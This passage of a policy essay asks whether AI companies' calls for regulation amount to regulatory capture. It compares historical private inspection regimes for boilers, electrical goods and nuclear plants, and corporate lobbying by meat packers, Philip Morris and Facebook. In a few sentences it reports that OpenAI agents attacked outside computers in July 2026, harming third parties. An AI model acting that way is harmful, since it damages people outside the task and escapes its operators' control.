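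The firms' restraint depends on how easily the public can organise. If the campaign cost 25, the firms could stop it by cutting the harm to 45. If it cost more than 30, nobody would campaign, and the firms would do nothing. If it cost only 2, the firms would have to cut the harm to 22, and they might prefer to risk a law. Maxwell and colleagues reach similar conclusions about very high and very low campaign costs. They also find that firms can prevent a law in more cases when allowed to coordinate their restraint.

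Maxwell and colleagues studied 17 toxic chemicals that no US law restricted at the time. Total releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, and states where more people belonged to conservation groups had lower releases. They used membership as a measure of the threat of regulation, and their statistical method allowed for the possibility that pollution drives people to join such groups. But membership could also reflect a threat of boycotts or lawsuits, and from 1987 the federal government required companies to disclose their releases. The results are consistent with the theory that firms cut pollution to prevent a law, but they don't show that this was the main reason.

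The model implies that, under certain conditions, forestalling a law leaves both firms and consumers better off than a political fight. In the example, the campaigners suffer 30 in harm if the firms forestall the law, or 20 in harm plus 10 in campaign costs if the law passes, so they lose 30 either way. The firms save money by forestalling it. But if some of the harm falls on people who take no part in the campaign, such as foreigners or future generations, those people would be better off with the law.

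Maxwell and colleagues also assume that firms can't undo their restraint, for example because they have built cleaner equipment into a factory. An AI company can rewrite a voluntary policy whenever it likes. If campaigners disband because the harm has fallen to 30, and the company then lets it rise again, the campaigners have to pay to start over. They therefore have a much better reason to abandon a campaign if someone outside the company can enforce its commitment than if the company can revoke it.

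Innes and Sam (2008) list both deterring lobbyists and encouraging tighter standards that raise rivals' costs among the possible motives for voluntary restraint. A company trying to avoid a law would adopt a practice and argue that no law is needed, whereas one trying to burden its rivals would also ask the government to impose the practice on everyone. When Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators, he also called on governments to make other frontier companies do the same. Trying to avoid a law is a poor explanation for that request. It better explains a developer that makes a similar promise but opposes a legal requirement.

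### The accusations and the replies

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic on X of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. Critics repeated the accusation in September 2026, after Amodei called for slower development. According to a column by Aditya Sinha in The New Indian Express, Donald Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Sacks argued that the leading developers don't need permission to slow down, that liability already makes them pay when their systems misbehave, and that METR shares investors and staff with Anthropic.

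The point about permission doesn't account for the race game. Sinha answers the point about liability well. The OpenAI agents that attacked outside computers in July 2026 harmed third parties, so customers had no reason to factor that harm into what they paid. Courts could make OpenAI compensate the victims, but only after the damage.

Hot Air, a conservative website, argued in December 2026 that Anthropic wants auditors with close ties to the company to oversee the whole industry. It also says Anthropic has circulated draft legislation in Congress. The draft reportedly covers any model trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, while California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶ and today's leading models use about 10²⁷. If that is accurate, the draft would cover developers that use a hundredth of the leaders' computing power, as the theory of raising rivals' costs would predict.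 There are also innocent reasons for a low threshold, since better methods let developers build more capable models with the same computing power. A revenue exemption in the draft could also spare many of the smaller developers.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, attacks the same proposals from the left. He thinks Amodei is sincere, but that all of his proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. The government would impose tests and audits that Anthropic has already adopted. Karpf wants public enforcement instead, and cites former Federal Trade Commission head Lina Khan's view that the agency could be much more aggressive. He complains that the rules would be too weak, whereas Hot Air objects to a "massive new regulatory regime". Both could be right, because rules that require little change from Anthropic could still burden its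 challengers.

Amodei has said that equating regulation with capture is an "overly simplified picture". In the passage that Hot Air quotes from his second essay, he says the regulation Anthropic supports "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". This answers the complaint about startups fairly well, unless Hot Air is right about the threshold. It doesn't answer a complaint from a frontier developer with a thirtieth of Anthropic's revenue. Few people seem persuaded so far. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had met with a "chilly reception" outside the company.

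Sinha argues that the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic in March 2026 weakens the capture story, because companies don't usually capture a regulator that is punishing them. The blacklisting is decent evidence that Anthropic had not captured the government, but little evidence about whether the company was trying to. Some of the accusers have commercial interests too. Sinha reports that the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI called Trump in August 2026 and stopped a proposed self-regulatory body, arguing that it would entrench the top three developers.

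### What it takes to prove capture

According to *What Is Regulatory Capture?* in the New Rambler Review, most people who allege capture make no rigorous attempt to prove it. Carpenter and Moss (2014) define capture more strictly, as regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's interest, through the industry's intent and action. A critic therefore has to show that the industry meant to change policy, that policy shifted as a result, and that the change harmed the public.

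The case that Anthropic's federal proposals amount to regulatory capture falls short on each count. Anthropic plainly wants to change policy, but it would lobby for the same rules if it only wanted to prevent a catastrophe. Amodei was still asking Congress to act at the end of November 2026, so no enacted version of his plan existed to compare with what Congress would have passed otherwise. Critics also haven't shown that his rules would leave the public worse off. They have grounds to suspect an attempt at capture, which is a much weaker claim than that capture has occurred.

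Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that regulatory capture can range from weak to strong, and that one way to identify the public interest is to look at the purposes written into statutes. That method will be more useful once an AI statute has been in force for a few years and outsiders can compare its enforcement with its stated purpose.

The same burden of proof applies to companies that lobby against rules. Moss and Carpenter call industry pressure to reduce regulation "corrosive capture", and they think it is now probably much more common than pressure to expand regulation. If so, the phone calls to Trump deserve at least as much suspicion as Amodei's essays.

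### Predictions that separate protection from other motives

Salop and colleagues suggest testing a rule by asking whether it could plausibly raise rivals' costs enough to bring in extra profit. If it couldn't, protection from competition doesn't explain the rule, but that alone wouldn't prove that the rule serves the public.

A leading developer's position on who should pay for audits can help reveal why it wants them. Suppose three developers have revenues of $65 billion, $2 billion and $500 million, and each needs a $20 million audit. A levy in proportion to revenue would charge them about $57.8 million, $1.8 million and $0.4 million. The leader would still pay less than 0.1% of its revenue. If such a levy was needed to get everyone audited, a leader that sincerely wanted audits, or wanted to escape a race, should accept it, but one that wanted to burden its challengers should insist that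 each company pay for its own audit.

The kind of waiting period a company supports could reveal just as much about its motives. Amodei's second essay proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Suppose the leader is 90 days ahead and the wait is 60 days. If the rule applies only to models that advance the whole field, the leader waits, its closest rival doesn't, and the lead shrinks to 30 days. If it applies to every company's own new model, both wait and the lead stays at 90 days. A company protecting its position would want every rival to wait, but so would a company in a race that feared a rival would use those 60 days to rush ahead. Support for the broader rule is therefore weak evidence of either motive. If the leader supported the narrower rule, which would shrink its lead, that would be strong evidence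 of sincerity.

The timing of a company's requests would also depend on its motive. A company seeking protection would ask for rules once it can meet them cheaply and challengers are starting to appear, even if no close rival is rushing. In the race account, a company's requests become more urgent as its nearest rivals catch up, and small challengers hardly matter. A company trying to forestall a law would announce voluntary measures when a bill looks likely to pass and lose interest when the bill fails. A sincere company would keep those measures after the bill failed, and would still support the bill if an amendment made the company's own next launch the first that regulators could block.

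## How steam boilers, electrical goods and nuclear power got their inspectors

Factory owners, insurers and power companies have all set up inspectors for their own industries. Some of the founders wanted to avoid state involvement, as the model of voluntary restraint predicts, but some of their inspectors still did good work. So for AI, it matters both why people asked for private inspection and what made it effective.

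### Steam boilers

British boiler explosions killed 209 people in the 1840s and 486 in the 1850s, according to Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*. Users sometimes put bricks on the safety valves to raise the pressure. One factory inspector knew of a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers.

In January 1855, 271 steam users founded an association in Manchester at the urging of William Fairbairn, a famous engineer. Members paid £2 to join and 30 shillings a year for each boiler. The association's inspectors reported on each boiler's condition but could only give advice. Fairbairn wanted both to prevent explosions and to remove "any pretence for Government inspection".

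Only a fraction of Manchester's boiler users joined the association. Its refusal to pay anything if a boiler it had inspected blew up put some users off, and from 1859 insurers won customers by offering inspection and cover together. By 1864 the association had lost so much business that it accepted financial liability too. However, users often bought a nominal insurance policy, of perhaps £100, to get a cheap inspection, and insurers with so little at stake sometimes didn't inspect the boiler.

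Boiler deaths rose to 710 in the 1860s. Better records and wider use of steam explain part of the rise, but deaths grew faster than the horsepower of Britain's fixed engines. Private inspectors covered too few boilers to stop the deaths. In 1869 three members of Parliament introduced a bill for government inspection, which would have covered far more. Directors of one boiler insurer went to London to lobby, and Bartrip thinks pressure from the inspection bodies probably defeated the bill. A parliamentary committee then rejected compulsory inspection. Its chairman also sat on the committee of the Manchester association.

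Things went better in Germany. Prussian officials had inspected boilers since 1856, but the more liberal state of Baden had no inspections. In January 1865 a cracked boiler exploded at a brewery in Mannheim, killing its attendant and seriously injuring four men. A year later 22 businessmen there founded a society to inspect and insure boilers. It was the forerunner of today's TÜV inspection companies. Few others joined at first, according to Meile der Innovationen's local history *Technical Supervisory Association 1866*. Then in 1868 Baden's trade ministry issued a decree calling on all boiler operators to join, and the society could employ its first engineer, Carl Isambert.

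On his first tour Isambert found many dangerous defects, including wedged safety valves. He also taught owners and their staff how to run the boilers. A year later he reported that none of the boilers he had inspected was in acute danger of exploding. Owners elsewhere copied the society, and by 1900 Germany had 28 such associations, whose 273 engineers watched over 89,000 boilers, according to TÜV NORD's *From DÜV to TÜV*. Around then the German states began to hand their own inspection duties to the associations. This saved the states money and let companies keep officials out of their factories.

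TÜV Rheinland counts 18 explosions among 60,000 German boilers in 1879 and 14 among 140,000 twenty years later. The rate fell by two-thirds, from 3 per 10,000 boilers to 1. The figures come from a company history, and the associations were not the only reason the rate fell. The state was inspecting boilers too, and Germany adopted binding rules for testing materials in 1881. Serious accidents continued for years. DW cites an 1881 explosion at Eschweiler as one of many that levelled factories.

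In the United States, an insurer led the move to inspect boilers. Boilers exploded almost every four days in the 1850s, and most people dismissed the explosions as acts of God, according to Munich Re's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*. Members of a discussion club founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company in 1866. According to Munich Re, they thought insurance would give owners a reason to accept inspection and would guarantee its quality, since an insurer that overlooks a cracked plate has to pay for the explosion.

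Progress was slow. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), reports that more than 2,000 American boilers exploded in the 1880s and that about 100,000 were in service by 1890. That is roughly two explosions a year for every 1,000 boilers, more than six times the German rate in 1879. The two countries may have counted explosions differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

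At Hartford's original rates, a factory with two boilers could buy $4,000 of cover for $40 a year. Fifty years later, according to Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, insurers spent about half of all boiler premiums on inspection, which would be $20 for this factory. At the explosion rate of the 1880s, an inspector who prevented every explosion would have saved the insurer only about $16 a year in claims. The estimate is rough and mixes decades, but it suggests that customers were paying for the inspection itself, and that the insurance was there partly to make the inspector careful. Fitch also thought that a manufacturer gained more from avoiding an explosion than from being compensated for one. In the ten years to 1915, inspectors found almost 1.7 million defects, more than a tenth of them dangerous.

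Hartford's early policies covered boilers, machinery and buildings. They covered the owner's liability for deaths and injuries only later, after new state compensation laws had made that liability more expensive. For decades, then, the insurer's financial interest was in protecting property, and workers benefited because preventing explosions also prevented deaths.

The insurer, Hartford, also wrote technical standards in 1888, and the boiler makers' association adopted them a year later, according to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*. But no state had a legal code for boilers until after March 1905, when an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. A boiler at another shoe factory, in Lynn, exploded in 1906. The governor demanded action, Massachusetts passed a law, and Ohio followed in 1911, as ASME recounts. ASME then wrote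 a code that any state could adopt and published it in 1915.

The committee that drafted the code included two boiler manufacturers, a steel producer, an insurance engineer and two professors. Some other manufacturers opposed limits on steam pressure. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business, accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company. His accusation roughly fits the theory of raising rivals' costs. But manufacturers also had an innocent reason to want a single code. One campaigner for uniform laws described a boiler that carried twenty-two stamps to satisfy different states' standards.

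In 1919, state inspectors formed a national board, which its founder described as the "enforcement body" for ASME's committee. Forty-nine of the fifty states eventually wrote parts of the code into law. ASME calls the resulting safety record "outstanding" but gives no accident figures, so it's hard to know how much the code achieved. Government inspection seems to have worked too. Most railway locomotives had no boiler insurance, but Fitch noticed a drop in their explosions within a few years after a federal commission decided to require its approval of their design and inspection.

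### Electrical goods

Fire insurers had a similar interest in electricity. William Merrill, a young engineer, inspected electrical installations at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, many of them new and unproven. The fair had no major electrical fire, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. In 1894 Merrill founded Underwriters Laboratories, or UL, with money from two insurers' associations. He began with $350 of equipment on the third floor of a fire insurance patrol station.

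Insurers wanted to know which products were likely to burn down the buildings they covered. Ordinary buyers couldn't tell either, and Merrill was struck by how easily people sold bogus fire protection equipment. UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago’s Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire* describes how the 1903 fire helped persuade him to offer a label that buyers could recognise. UL introduced it in 1906 for products that protect life. The label was a practical answer to Akerlof's problem because it let makers of sound extinguishers prove their quality to buyers who couldn't test them.

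UL had no legal power of its own, but its engineers helped insurers develop building codes after the San Francisco earthquake of 1906 and helped write early national electrical codes, according to the company history *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*. A builder who installed untested equipment could then fail a city inspection, and an insurer could refuse to cover the building. Retailers also had reason to prefer goods with UL's mark, since customers might blame the shop for a fire. A manufacturer could therefore need the mark to reach buyers even where no law required it.

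This arrangement gives manufacturers a motive to press for easy tests, but UL seems to have resisted at least some of the time. It asked whether a consumer product could cause a shock, a fire or an injury, and it didn't list a flat iron until 1926, when it tested one with automatic temperature control. The insurers behind UL would have paid for many of the fires that a lenient test allowed.

The accident record is the weakest part of this case. More than 6 million fire extinguishers carried the UL mark by 1923, and UL marks now appear on over 22 billion products a year, but these figures don't show how many fires UL prevented. A fall in electrical fires could also come from better materials or building codes, although UL contributed to those as well.

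### Nuclear power

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, in March 1979 remains the worst accident in American nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, graded reactors and had given Three Mile Island B's before the accident, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*. Later in 1979 the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they fund.

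They did so because an accident at one company's reactor could damage all of them. A description of INPO published by the NRC gives this as the reason for the industry's support, and Rees took the title of *Hostages of Each Other*, his 1994 study of the industry after Three Mile Island, from the same idea. The companies were also tied together financially. Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the NRC, points out that the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, in effect made the plants insure each other. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

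INPO sends teams to evaluate each plant and its corporate office. It also accredits training, analyses accidents and near misses, and helps struggling plants. Between visits it tracks each plant's component data, power output and number of events. If it finds a large enough gap, it records an area for improvement, as an INPO executive explained in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). After each evaluation, INPO scores the site from 1 (best) to 4.

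INPO doesn't publish these scores, but it uses them to put pressure on chief executives. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, the executives meet in a closed session at an annual conference and see plants ranked from best to worst. An executive whose plant is near the bottom has to face colleagues who could suffer for his mistakes and who know enough about running reactors to see through his excuses.

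Because INPO keeps its scores confidential, people who live near a plant can't find out how it scored, and outside researchers can't check whether INPO judges plants correctly or whether those with poor scores improve. Defenders of this confidentiality reply that plant staff are franker with inspectors when their admissions won't appear in a newspaper, and that the public also has the NRC, which licenses the plants, inspects them itself and can punish violations. This defence seems reasonable for INPO, but it depends on the NRC, since the public would have to trust an industry whose only inspector kept its findings confidential.

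It is also hard to say how much INPO achieved, because the NRC was regulating the same plants. Rees credits the industry with an extraordinary transformation in safety and considers self-regulation a surprising success, but the NRC also overhauled its own rating system after Three Mile Island. Meltdowns were already rare, so the absence of a worse one since 1979 is weak evidence for the effectiveness of either body. The two still work alongside each other, and INPO wrote a section on the industry's safety work for the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, from May 2026.

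### Whether frontier AI meets the same conditions

All these inspectors had specific hazards to look for. Boiler inspectors checked for corrosion and faulty valves, UL tested for shock and fire, and nuclear risk assessments concentrate on damage to the reactor core. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) wrote that AI presents a "broader and a vaguer" range of risks. He thought mature methods for assessing these risks could take decades to develop, and suggested that companies adopt rough methods early and keep revising them.

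Germany's boiler inspectors also began without agreed standards. When Isambert made his first tour in 1868, inspectors decided for themselves what a safe boiler looked like, and binding rules for testing materials didn't arrive until 1881. But they could still recognise a wedged valve. Similarly, Anthropic left its bioweapon filters off for 133 million contractor chats, and an auditor could find a fault like that without first settling how dangerous the model was. The lack of agreed measurements is a good reason not to certify a model as safe, but auditors can still find such faults and shouldn't be kept out because of it.

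Inspectors also learned from frequent accidents what to look for, and everyone else could see from them whether inspection was working. Karnofsky noted in 2024 that researchers had no cases of AI-assisted weapons production to study. Investigators have since had a serious accident to learn from, the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, but they can learn more from it about hacking than about weapons. Boiler insurers had a similar problem with their largest disasters. Fitch thought these were as hard to predict as earthquakes and concluded that the wisest course was to provide the best possible inspection. Visible accidents aren't enough to bring about compulsory inspection, since 710 deaths in a decade didn't do so in Britain.

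AI does not yet have inspectors who pay for the damage when they miss a fault. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, take the TÜV as their model and hope that insurers will offer lower premiums to companies that accept outside assessment. They concede that this is harder for AI than for cars, because the damage could be global, and they want laws that make developers clearly responsible for harm. Hartford's history supports the case for such laws, since its policies came to cover deaths and injuries as state laws made employers pay for them.

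In the meantime, Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading developer pay perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million, into a common fund. The fund would choose the assessors, so no developer could threaten to hire a different one. That would remove one bad incentive, but an assessor would still lose little by missing a danger. Shielding developers from liability if they pass an audit would make matters worse. Fairbairn wanted something similar in 1870, when he insisted that nobody was to blame if a boiler exploded after a proper inspection.

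A shared reputation gives AI developers less reason to cooperate on safety than it gives nuclear operators. AI developers would all suffer if an accident led to a public backlash or a harsh law. But they compete for the same customers, while power companies mostly served separate territories, so one developer's minor accident may increase another's sales. INPO's system also depends on operators sharing their mistakes, which AI developers would be more reluctant to do for fear of revealing trade secrets. Competition law could also be an obstacle, though Koivula and Tlaie think an independent administrator would help with that when the companies pool money.

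Private inspection reached the most users where a government backed it. Mannheim's society had few members until the ministry issued its decree. Fairbairn's association in Manchester had no decree, and most of the city's boiler users stayed outside it. Frontier AI is between the two, since California and New York have laws but there is no federal one. On this evidence, a developer that wants outside inspection to work should also want a law requiring it, including for itself. A developer that offers inspection as a reason not to legislate is following Fairbairn, who may have cared sincerely about explosions but whose approach had limited reach.

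## When meat packers, cigarette makers and social media firms asked for regulation

Fairbairn wanted private inspection to keep the government away, but some companies have asked the government to regulate them. America's largest meat packers did so in the 1880s, Philip Morris in 2000 and Facebook in 2019. All of them had lost the trust of people they depended on. They were less welcoming when someone proposed a specific rule or tried to examine them.

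### Meat inspection

Between 1879 and 1881, Germany and several other European countries banned American pork, citing hog cholera and trichinosis, a disease caused by worms in undercooked meat. American meat exports fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million in 1882, according to *Playing the Defense* (Newman, 2024). Newman, an economist and fellow of the libertarian Mises Institute, blames protectionism for the bans but accepts that the Chicago packers, like everyone else, sold infected pork.

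Three of those packers, Armour, Swift and Morris, were so large that critics called them the Beef Trust. At first they hesitated to support inspection of exports, since asking for it might look like admitting their meat was unsafe. Then they saw that it could reassure buyers. An Armour representative later explained that the company knew its meat was good, "but the inspection acts as a guarantee by the government". In 1884 their lobbyist asked for voluntary inspection at the packers' own expense, but by the end of the decade they wanted taxpayers to pay for it.

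The meat packers also wanted to choose how inspection worked. An 1890 bill would have required meat to be inspected at the port and salted meat to spend sixty days in salt. Armour's lobbyist persuaded Congress to allow inspection in Chicago and to require it for salted meat only when the importing country insisted. Germany and other countries kept their bans, objecting that the law didn't cover carcasses. So in March 1891 Congress made inspection compulsory for exports, before and after slaughter, and optional for meat going to other American states.

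The packers got most of what they wanted. Several countries lifted their bans, though Germany kept protecting its own producers, and exports recovered from $59 million in 1889 to $114 million in 1900. Inspected products also sold for slightly more at home, and the government spent most of its inspection budget on the large firms. But the packers lost money whenever an inspector condemned an animal. Newman reports that they secretly sold condemned meat to Americans, until the agriculture secretary persuaded Congress in 1895 to penalise the practice. The packers thought the inspectors were too strict, and many scientists agreed that cooking made such meat safe. Still, the packers evidently valued the government guarantee more than the inspection, since they advertised the guarantee while secretly selling meat that had failed.

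Small firms, too, sought safety rules that would hurt their competitors. In 1889 local butchers lobbied twenty state legislatures to require inspection of live animals, which would have kept out beef slaughtered in Chicago. Libecap (1992), in *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection*, traces the 1891 law partly to local slaughterhouses that were losing business to cheap refrigerated beef, and to farmers who feared the packers' power over livestock prices. He found "no evidence of a major health issue at that time over beef consumption" (quoted in Mises Wiki, *Meat packing*). This gives reason to doubt that danger to American beef eaters led to the 1891 law, but little can be concluded from it about pork or the much broader law that followed.

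In February 1906 Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel about Chicago's slaughterhouses in which diseased animals and poisoned rats ended up in the meat. Meat sales fell. Senator Albert Beveridge proposed a bill to require inspection of meat crossing state lines, set government rules on sanitation, and charge the packers for the inspections. In *Conditions in Chicago Stock Yards*, President Roosevelt (1906) urged Congress to pass the bill and attached a damning report by two investigators.

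The packers' spokesman, Thomas Wilson, told a House committee that the government could send as many inspectors as it liked, "provided we do not have to pay for them". He also complained that smaller firms had a "tremendous advantage" because they escaped inspection and so had no animals condemned. The stock raisers, whose prices had fallen, were more flexible about who paid. The Oregonian (1906) reported that one said they wanted the government to pay but would "pay any cost" if that caused trouble, because only a bill that suited the President would calm the public.

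The packers' allies in the House rewrote the proposal. The Evening Post's *Inspection of Meal* (1906) reported that the House committee had set aside $2 million so the government would pay for inspections, and that labels would guarantee the meat was wholesome but would not have to state when it was made. The committee's bill also let courts review inspectors' decisions. The committee later agreed to drop that provision, according to the Taranaki Daily News' *American Meat Trade* (1906). When the Senate accepted the amended bill, the Manawatu Herald's *Meat Inspection Bill* (1906) described the packers as "jubilant". Beveridge tried again the next year to make packers print the date of canning, but negotiators from the two houses deleted his amendment.

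The model in ProMarket offers one explanation for why the big packers accepted strict sanitation but fought over the bill for inspectors. Large firms may welcome a rule that raises fixed costs because it drives out small competitors, but that reason doesn't apply to a cost on every unit they sell. Rebuilding a plant is mostly a fixed cost, and the big packers already had modern plants. By 1908 they slaughtered about 60% of the animals that federal inspectors examined, so if the charge had risen with the number of animals, they would have paid about $1.2 million of a $2 million bill. The packers can't have opposed the date label to burden their rivals, since it would have applied to every canner. They may have wanted to sell old stock, or feared that buyers would reject cans that were old but sound.

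Small packers fared worst. The government could decline to inspect a plant that wasn't worth the expense, and that plant then had to stop selling to other states. Newman counts 923 interstate packers in 1906 and 300 in 1910. The government was inspecting more plants than before, so some of the firms that left interstate trade may have limited their sales to their home states rather than closed. Over the same period, Armour's profits rose from 6% to more than 9% of its net worth. The industry estimated that the law had added about a quarter to the price of meat, but I treat that figure with caution because it came from packers with a grievance.

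The public got inspection of all meat that crossed state lines. Newman concedes that federal regulation improved the quality of meat, though he thinks better refrigeration and transport would have reduced the danger anyway. Weighing the benefit against higher prices would require knowing how many illnesses the inspectors prevented, which his figures don't include.

Historians disagree about whose interests this law was meant to serve. Gabriel Kolko wrote in 1963 that the big packers were "warm friends of regulation, especially when it primarily affected their innumerable small competitors". Newman agrees that the big packers benefited but denies that they set out to create a cartel. He argues that they were fending off hostile bills from reformers and rivals, and turned one to their advantage. Others, including John Braeman and James Young, think the government was acting in the public interest.

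The order of events supports the historians who stress public pressure, since Beveridge's bill followed the scandal and the packers fought it. The amendments support Newman's account of how the law took its final shape. Kolko's evidence from companies' friendly statements about regulation is weaker. Burt (2015) criticises Kolko's work on railroads for relying on statements that companies made under threat of legislation. Armour's promise in July 1906 that nobody would support the new law more heartily has a similar weakness, because by then the company had to accept it.

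### Cigarettes and the company's own files

Philip Morris left much better evidence of its motives. In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over tobacco. Philip Morris, the largest tobacco company, and four competitors sued to stop it, and they won in the Supreme Court in March 2000. Soon afterwards Philip Morris began campaigning for Congress to give the FDA some of that authority.

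A 1998 legal settlement with 46 states opened the tobacco industry's files. For *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, McDaniel and Malone (2005) searched those files and found about 3,000 relevant documents, most of them from 2000 and 2001.

The company had tested its public explanation before giving it in detail. It hired researchers to test possible reasons for supporting regulation on 12 focus groups, which found business motives more believable than moral ones. After a national poll gave similar results, an internal memo listed stability, predictability and uniformity as core messages, along with ensuring that only informed adults smoked. The company's admission that regulation would be good for business was therefore partly a product of market research, which is a reason to be cautious about taking it as a sign of candor.

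Steve Parrish, a senior vice president, told the board in March 2001 that supporting regulation would help Philip Morris be seen as a normal, legitimate company and end its isolation. In the poll, telling people about this support had cut the share with an unfavourable view of the company from 50% to 35%. The company also considered some regulation inevitable, and expected a milder law from the Republican Congress of 2001 than from a later Democratic one. This resembles the model in which polluters cut emissions to prevent a law, except that Philip Morris hoped a mild law would prevent a strict one.

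In an earlier memo, from 1998, Philip Morris lawyer Mark Berlind warned that applying the FDA's test for drugs to cigarettes could lead to "a new Prohibition", according to Anne Landman of the advocacy site PR Watch. Under that test, the FDA has to ban any drug that isn't safe and effective. He recommended supporting a law that would stop manufacturers from adding to the dangers of smoking but leave adults free to accept the existing ones.

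The company's detailed demands followed from this. McDaniel and Malone show that it opposed letting the FDA remove nicotine entirely or make cigarettes taste unappealing. It wanted text-only warnings, without the pictures of diseased organs that Canada had introduced. It insisted on keeping labels such as "light", even after the National Cancer Institute reported that these cigarettes didn't reduce health risks. It also wanted the FDA to judge a "reduced risk" cigarette by its benefit to the individual smoker. Health groups had reason to prefer a test that counted the effects on everyone, because a slightly safer cigarette can do harm overall if it persuades enough people not to quit.

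Philip Morris left its most valuable demand out of its published position paper. It wanted to keep a 1965 law that stopped states from requiring their own warnings on packs, and that courts had interpreted as blocking certain lawsuits against the industry. This was the one issue the company considered worth losing the whole new law over. When Senator Bill Frist's staff drafted a bill that would have repealed the protection, the company's chief lobbyist told them it would do "everything in our power to kill this bill".

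The company's public statements about particular bills were also unreliable. Parrish told the *Washington Post* in 2001 that the company had "significant problems" with one bill and did not back it. Yet its public relations firm appears to have drafted talking points and letters for the bill's sponsor. Competitors' opposition helped hide the company's role. One of the company's lawyers told a congressman that this opposition was "actually a good thing" because it kept the effort from looking "pro-tobacco".

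In 2004 Philip Morris endorsed a bill that the main health groups also supported, although many of its provisions differed from those in the bills the company had favoured earlier. The bill failed. McDaniel and Malone think the company probably knew that it would, in which case the endorsement carried no risk, but they had no internal documents from 2004 to confirm this.

That explanation can't account for Philip Morris's support of a similar law, which Congress passed in 2009. The law banned "light" labels, required picture warnings and required the FDA to judge reduced-risk products by their effect on the whole population, all of which the company had resisted. The company did get one important limit on the FDA's power, since only Congress can ban cigarettes or cut their nicotine to zero. Philip Morris did fairly well on the test of whether a firm stands by a rule that burdens it, but its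 files show that a company can pass this test mainly for the sake of its image.

Smaller competitors, including R.J. Reynolds, complained that the law would protect Philip Morris and its leading brand, Marlboro. The complaint makes sense, since limits on advertising make it harder to win over a leader's customers. But the same limits may also keep teenagers from starting to smoke, so the law could protect Philip Morris and still be good for public health.

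It is harder to say whether this regulation was good for public health. Removing "light" labels probably helped, because they misled people. Smoking has kept falling since 2009, but it was already falling before then. Regulation also risked giving people false reassurance. In a 2005 UCSF statement, Ruth Malone pointed out that 63% of people in the company's own research thought FDA regulation would lead others to believe that cigarettes can be safe. A certificate for an AI model could mislead people in the same way if they took "inspected" to mean "harmless".

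### Social media and Europe's data law

In March 2019 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, called for new rules on harmful content, election integrity, privacy and data portability, which lets users move their data between services. *Mark Zuckerberg Has Made the Case Against a Fragmented Internet* (Meyer, 2019) called this a huge shift for the company. It came a year after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained millions of Facebook users' data. It also came days after Facebook was criticized over a gunman's live broadcast of a massacre in New Zealand (Los Angeles Times, *Facebook’s Mark Zuckerberg calls for more government regulation of internet*, 2019). Zuckerberg wrote that, starting from scratch, "we wouldn't ask companies to make these judgments alone". Common rules would also have let Facebook share the blame for its decisions.

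Zuckerberg did not endorse a particular bill, so Facebook had no clauses to oppose, and the next best evidence is how it treated outside researchers. A team at New York University built a browser extension that let volunteers share the political advertisements they saw on Facebook. This work bore directly on election integrity, one of Zuckerberg's four areas. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, saying it was protecting privacy under its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. An official at the agency replied that the settlement did not require this.

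Three years later the company, by then called Meta, closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to see which posts were spreading. Its replacement was open to fewer people and excluded most news organisations. Privacy gave Facebook some reason to be careful with the New York team, since Cambridge Analytica had got its data through an academic. But it is a poor explanation for closing CrowdTangle, because that tool covered public posts.

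Zuckerberg also wanted other countries to adopt privacy rules like the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The law, which has applied since 25 May 2018, limits how companies collect and share personal data, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. By the time he recommended it, GDPR had given Facebook an at least temporary advantage over smaller competitors.

In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied the vendors that provide websites with advertising, audience measurement and similar services. They visited more than 27,000 popular websites repeatedly during 2018, using a connection that made them look like a user in France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted. They began with over 375,000 links between sites and vendors. In the table, concentration rises when the largest vendors hold more of the market.

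| Change since before the law applied | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Links to all vendors | −15% | Back to the earlier level |
| Concentration, all vendors | +17% | Back to the earlier level |
| Links to advertising vendors | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration, advertising vendors | +25.3% | +6.3% |

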